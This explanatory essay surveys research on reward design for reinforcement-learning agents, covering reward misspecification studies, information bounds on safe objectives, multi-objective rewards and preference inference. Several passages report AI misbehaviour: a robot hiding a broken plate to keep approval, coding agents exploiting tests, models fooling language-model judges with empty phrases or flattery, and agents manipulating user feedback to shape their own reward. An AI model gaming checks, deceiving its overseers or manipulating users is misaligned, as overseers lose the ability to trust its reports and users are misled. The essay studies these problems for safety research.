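When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted reward functions were correct, in the sense that an agent following the best policy for that reward would eat as often as possible. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% were. One participant chose these numbers:

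| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

With these rewards, the best policy is never to leave the water, even though the numbers look sensible as ratings of how good each situation is. An agent that stays there and keeps drinking collects about 0.3 per step forever. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that heads for it has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way, and then loses a point at every hungry step back to the water. Most participants (83%) picked numbers by rating situations this way, and only 30% remarked on how the rewards would add up over time.

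Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants overfitted their rewards, meaning 15 of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct in the easier layout. Each of the 15 had rejected another reward function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is easy to do, because participants tried about four reward functions each, and a rejected one will often do much better with some algorithm. The finding about incorrect rewards is more troubling. People who work on a real product for months may make fewer mistakes than participants who spent an hour on an unfamiliar grid, but they also need a reward function with more than four numbers.

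Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. A designer can then tune the second reward without losing track of the objective, though a bad one will still produce bad behaviour.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes checking a reward function by comparing its ranking of possible behaviours with a person's ranking. This check could catch the reward for drinking forever if somebody thought to include that behaviour in the comparison. It may mislead designers if people misstate their preferences.

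### How much a safe objective would have to convey

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a very capable agent safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes and that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. The designer's true preferences give every outcome a score between −1 and 1. The agent has only an approximation of these scores, called a proxy. It knows exactly how the world works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

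Under the paper's definition, an agent's performance is catastrophic if its average true score is below a threshold V†, which lies between the scores of two agents. The first knows nothing about the world or about what people want. It is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is superintelligent but has an arbitrary objective. It scores far worse because it can rearrange the world to suit that objective.

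The theorem states that if the agent avoids catastrophe, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ q),

where D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

Here r* stands for the true scores and r̂ for the proxy, so the left side is the number of bits the proxy carries about what the designer wants. p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about one exact outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest. q is the average true score, plus half the standard deviation, of an agent with an objective unrelated to anyone's preferences. D is larger when such an agent does worse.

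The factor 1/p is there because the agent may be unable to produce a given good outcome, so the designer has to supply alternatives. If only one outcome in a million is achievable, the agent has to go through about a million good ones before it finds one it can produce.

Suppose V† is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A designer could easily supply a file of that size. The requirement becomes prohibitive only at more extreme values. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, but these figures are illustrations, not measurements.

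The theorem also assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned that a blackout in May is bad would have learned nothing about a blackout in June. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same score. In this version, p is the chance of reaching some outcome in a group, which could be much higher.

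They argue that p would still be tiny, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all out of reach. That seems wrong for broad groups. An agent might have almost no chance of producing one exact sequence of sensor readings and still be nearly certain to keep the lights on. If p is 0.5, the requirement in the example falls from 4 million bits to 8.

Another condition is that what people want is unrelated to what is achievable. This is doubtful too, since people formed their preferences by living in this world.

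So the theorem describes a way a fixed objective could fail, but it doesn't show that realistic ones will. It is still useful for comparing signals, because it concerns only information about preferences. An accurate map or a million error messages would make the agent more capable, but they wouldn't make its objective safer unless they also revealed what people want. Similarly, splitting the reward into parts helps only if the designer uses the parts to convey preferences that the single number left out.

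Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy does better than acting blindly if the agent is suitably limited in how hard it pursues that proxy. The result requires a mild condition on the blind policies. Developers impose similar limits when they stop training early or keep a language model close to its original version. But the proof doesn't show where to set the limit, and a tighter limit means giving up more of what the agent could have achieved.

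### Separate rewards for separate values

In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley compare the agent that collects round pebbles to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They want designers to give an agent separate rewards for its main task, safety, legality and social norms, along with a utility function that describes how its user would trade these off.

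One advantage is that the agent could explain its choices, for example by reporting that going left takes a few seconds longer but halves the risk of hitting someone. A designer could also use several independently written rewards for the same value, so that one mistake does less damage. In their earlier research on side effects, Vamplew and colleagues found that on some problems an agent with a single reward was much harder to tune to behave safely.

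The designer still has to write the utility function, and richer signals add new ways to get it wrong. Suppose a delivery robot should make no more than 5 units of noise per night, and it makes none on half the nights and 8 on the other half. It meets the limit if the designer applies it to the average, which is 4, but exceeds it on half the nights. Vamplew and colleagues count it as an advantage that an agent with vector rewards can work with either interpretation, but a designer who hasn't noticed the difference may apply the limit the wrong way.

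A commenter on a post by Vamplew and colleagues asked why dividing the reward into channels should be an especially good way to convey human values. The group replied that a single reward is hard to specify well, can make the best compromise impossible to learn, and adapts poorly when values change. These are fair points, but separate channels don't help with a value that nobody thought to include. The group also concedes that its methods usually need more computation and that researchers have studied them much less.

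Steven Byrnes makes a different safety argument in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), which he describes as brainstorming. The agent would learn a separate value for each part of its reward and add them up only when it compares plans. Suppose a household robot gets rewards for doing chores and for its owner's approval, and it has just broken a plate:

| Plan | Value from chores | Value from approval | Total |
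|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Hide the plate | 0 | 7 | 7 |

From the totals alone, the owner could see that the robot prefers to hide the plate, but not why. The separate values show that the preference comes from approval. If she removes approval from the sum, the robot immediately prefers to clean. An agent that had stored only the totals would have to unlearn the old reward one step at a time, the same way value spread back through the corridor. Byrnes compares this delay to a car whose wheels respond slowly to the steering wheel.

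Byrnes expects the method to add a few per cent of overhead, because a neural network would need only a few more outputs. The robot's habits would change more slowly than its values, so it might still think of hiding the plate, but it would find the plan unattractive once it evaluated the idea. Byrnes thinks the method could be a useful part of a control system, because the dangerous plans are the new and clever ones, and an agent would almost certainly evaluate those before acting on them. He expects it to help a little without solving the problem.

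The owner can learn less from a label such as "approval" than it seems. Cooking a good dinner could also have an approval value of 7, so the owner couldn't use the numbers to tell an honest plan from a deceptive one. Removing approval would also make the robot less likely to cook. Labels can also become inaccurate. If a program checks whether the robot has obeyed a command, and the robot learns to fool the program, the value labelled "obedience" will no longer measure obedience.

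### When a means becomes an end

The agents in the food-and-water grid did best when their reward penalised thirst, even though the designer cared only about eating. Suppose an agent becomes able to eat while thirsty halfway through its life. Trips to the water now only take time away from eating, but the agent will keep making them if the penalty for thirst outweighs the reward it loses by eating less.

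An agent rewarded only for eating would also keep drinking at first, because it has learned that drinking leads to food. But drinking would no longer improve its chances of eating, so further learning could correct the habit unless its designer had switched learning off.

Byrnes gives the human example of a man who watches football because it helps him fit in with his friends, and who over the years comes to see himself as a football fan. If he suddenly stopped caring what people thought of him, he would probably still watch the next match. Byrnes expects the habit to fade over weeks or months, because it depends on the social reward only indirectly.

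A designer can therefore choose how strongly to commit an agent to a subgoal. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, and OaK evaluates its options by the main reward, so in both designs the agent can eventually drop a subgoal that no longer helps. Rewarding the subgoal directly teaches the agent faster in some cases, but the designer then has to notice when to stop rewarding it.

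### Telling what an agent wants from what it believes

If an agent heads for the water when it should be eating, its designer could conclude either that it wants water or that it wants food and wrongly expects to find it there. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to answer questions like this.

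They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes the agent's false beliefs, biases and lapses of memory. For any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that connects them. For example, an agent that always goes right in the corridor fits all of these descriptions:

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
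|---|---|
| Food | Perfectly |
| To avoid food | As badly as possible, so it always takes the worst action |
| To step right, whichever cell it is in | By taking the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing | It goes right whatever its reward is |

Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows its whole policy. They also consider having the observer choose the simplest description, the one a program could produce with the least code, but this fails too. Any complete description determines the policy, and it takes very little extra code to turn a policy into a description in which the agent has no goal and simply follows that policy, so this empty description is always among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes little code, so describing an agent as seeking food well is about as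 simple as describing it as avoiding food badly.

The result holds for programming languages that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the description people would consider correct is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail.

People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make. Researchers make such assumptions about machines too. When they conclude that the CoinRun agents' goal was to reach the end of the level, they assume that the agents were good at pursuing their goal, and not just bad at collecting coins.

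The designer of an artificial agent can sometimes look inside it. If the agent in the grid has a transition model separate from its reward function, the designer can check whether it predicts food at the water. In a table of Q-values, a high entry for walking to the water could come from a wrong belief or a wrong reward, and the designer can't tell which from the entry alone. This is a good reason to keep knowledge separate from the goal, but only if people can understand the model. A large neural network may be as hard to interpret as the behaviour it produces.

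### Fooling the judge

A coding agent may be able to fake a program's error messages by changing the program that produces them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) measures how often agents exploit tests. It gives an agent tests that contradict its instructions, so the agent can pass only by violating the instructions.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues describe another weakness of language models that act as judges. Judges comparing an answer with a correct one often accepted a single colon, or an empty phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". The researchers had noticed this when a model they were training stopped solving problems and produced little except such phrases.

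A rubric gives the judge a list of criteria to check, which makes its standards easier to read. But an agent can learn to satisfy the criteria without giving a better answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang and colleagues (2025) saw their model exploit some criteria early in training. They studied its answers and added a rubric against tricks such as flattering the user or praising the answer's own quality. This kind of repair requires someone to read the answers and recognise the trick.

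Written judgements make it easier to find out why a bad answer scored well. A score of 0.9 gives no clue, but a comment that praises the answer as "thorough" at least suggests where to look. A designer can also keep the comments out of the reward, as STRIDE does, but that requires an independent way to check answers, which is easy to find for arithmetic and hard to find for medical advice.

### Letting the user adjust the reward

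In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that agents should learn mainly from signals they can measure in the world, while users guide the choice of signals. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* gives resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and test results as examples. People's reports can also count if they describe the effects of the agent's actions. Antonelli (2025), in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience*, quotes the examples of a user reporting whether a cake was tasty or how much a headache hurts.

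*DeepMind built an AI that invents*, a commentary on the proposal, describes two levels, in which the user sets a broad goal and the agent learns from measured signals chosen to fit it. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), the agent can gradually adjust its reward function in response to user feedback, adding some measurements and removing others.

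Suppose a user wants to get fitter, and the agent's reward is the fall in her resting heart rate. Exercise lowers heart rate, but so do beta blockers. If the agent recommends pills, she can object, and the reward function can then include how far she can run. She doesn't have to anticipate every bad recommendation, which is an improvement on a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues also suggest continual updating as a way around their theorem, though they leave open when it would be enough.

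But an agent that can influence her feedback can influence its own reward function. It could persuade her that running doesn't matter, or that she feels better than she does. Asking for her opinion more often wouldn't solve this, because it would also give the agent more chances to shape her opinion.

Byrnes criticises the proposal in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). In the discussion below the post, he says he expects developers to train out flagrant lying and cheating, because they can easily get feedback on both. He worries more about future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, unlike today's language models, which get most of theirs from imitating text. He expects such an agent to be sociopathic, and thinks it makes no difference whether it thinks explicitly about its reward or has come to regard ruthless behaviour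 as right.

He is less worried about goal misgeneralisation in an agent that never stops learning. Once the agent has acted in an unfamiliar situation and received a reward, the situation is no longer unfamiliar. He makes exceptions for actions that can't be reversed and for situations the agent deliberately avoids.

Byrnes thinks it would help to understand human social instincts, such as the drive to feel liked, well enough to build something similar into a reward function. He presents this as useful research, not a finished plan. One participant in the discussion asked what would stop agents from satisfying that drive by forming a group that only admired one another. The participant also asked whether the world might change faster than anyone could edit the reward. Byrnes acknowledged that he doesn't fully understand human social instincts, but said people already entrust the future to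 the next generation without knowing what it will choose. The participant replied that this has been acceptable only because later generations could repair earlier ones' mistakes, and that AI may soon make some mistakes permanent.
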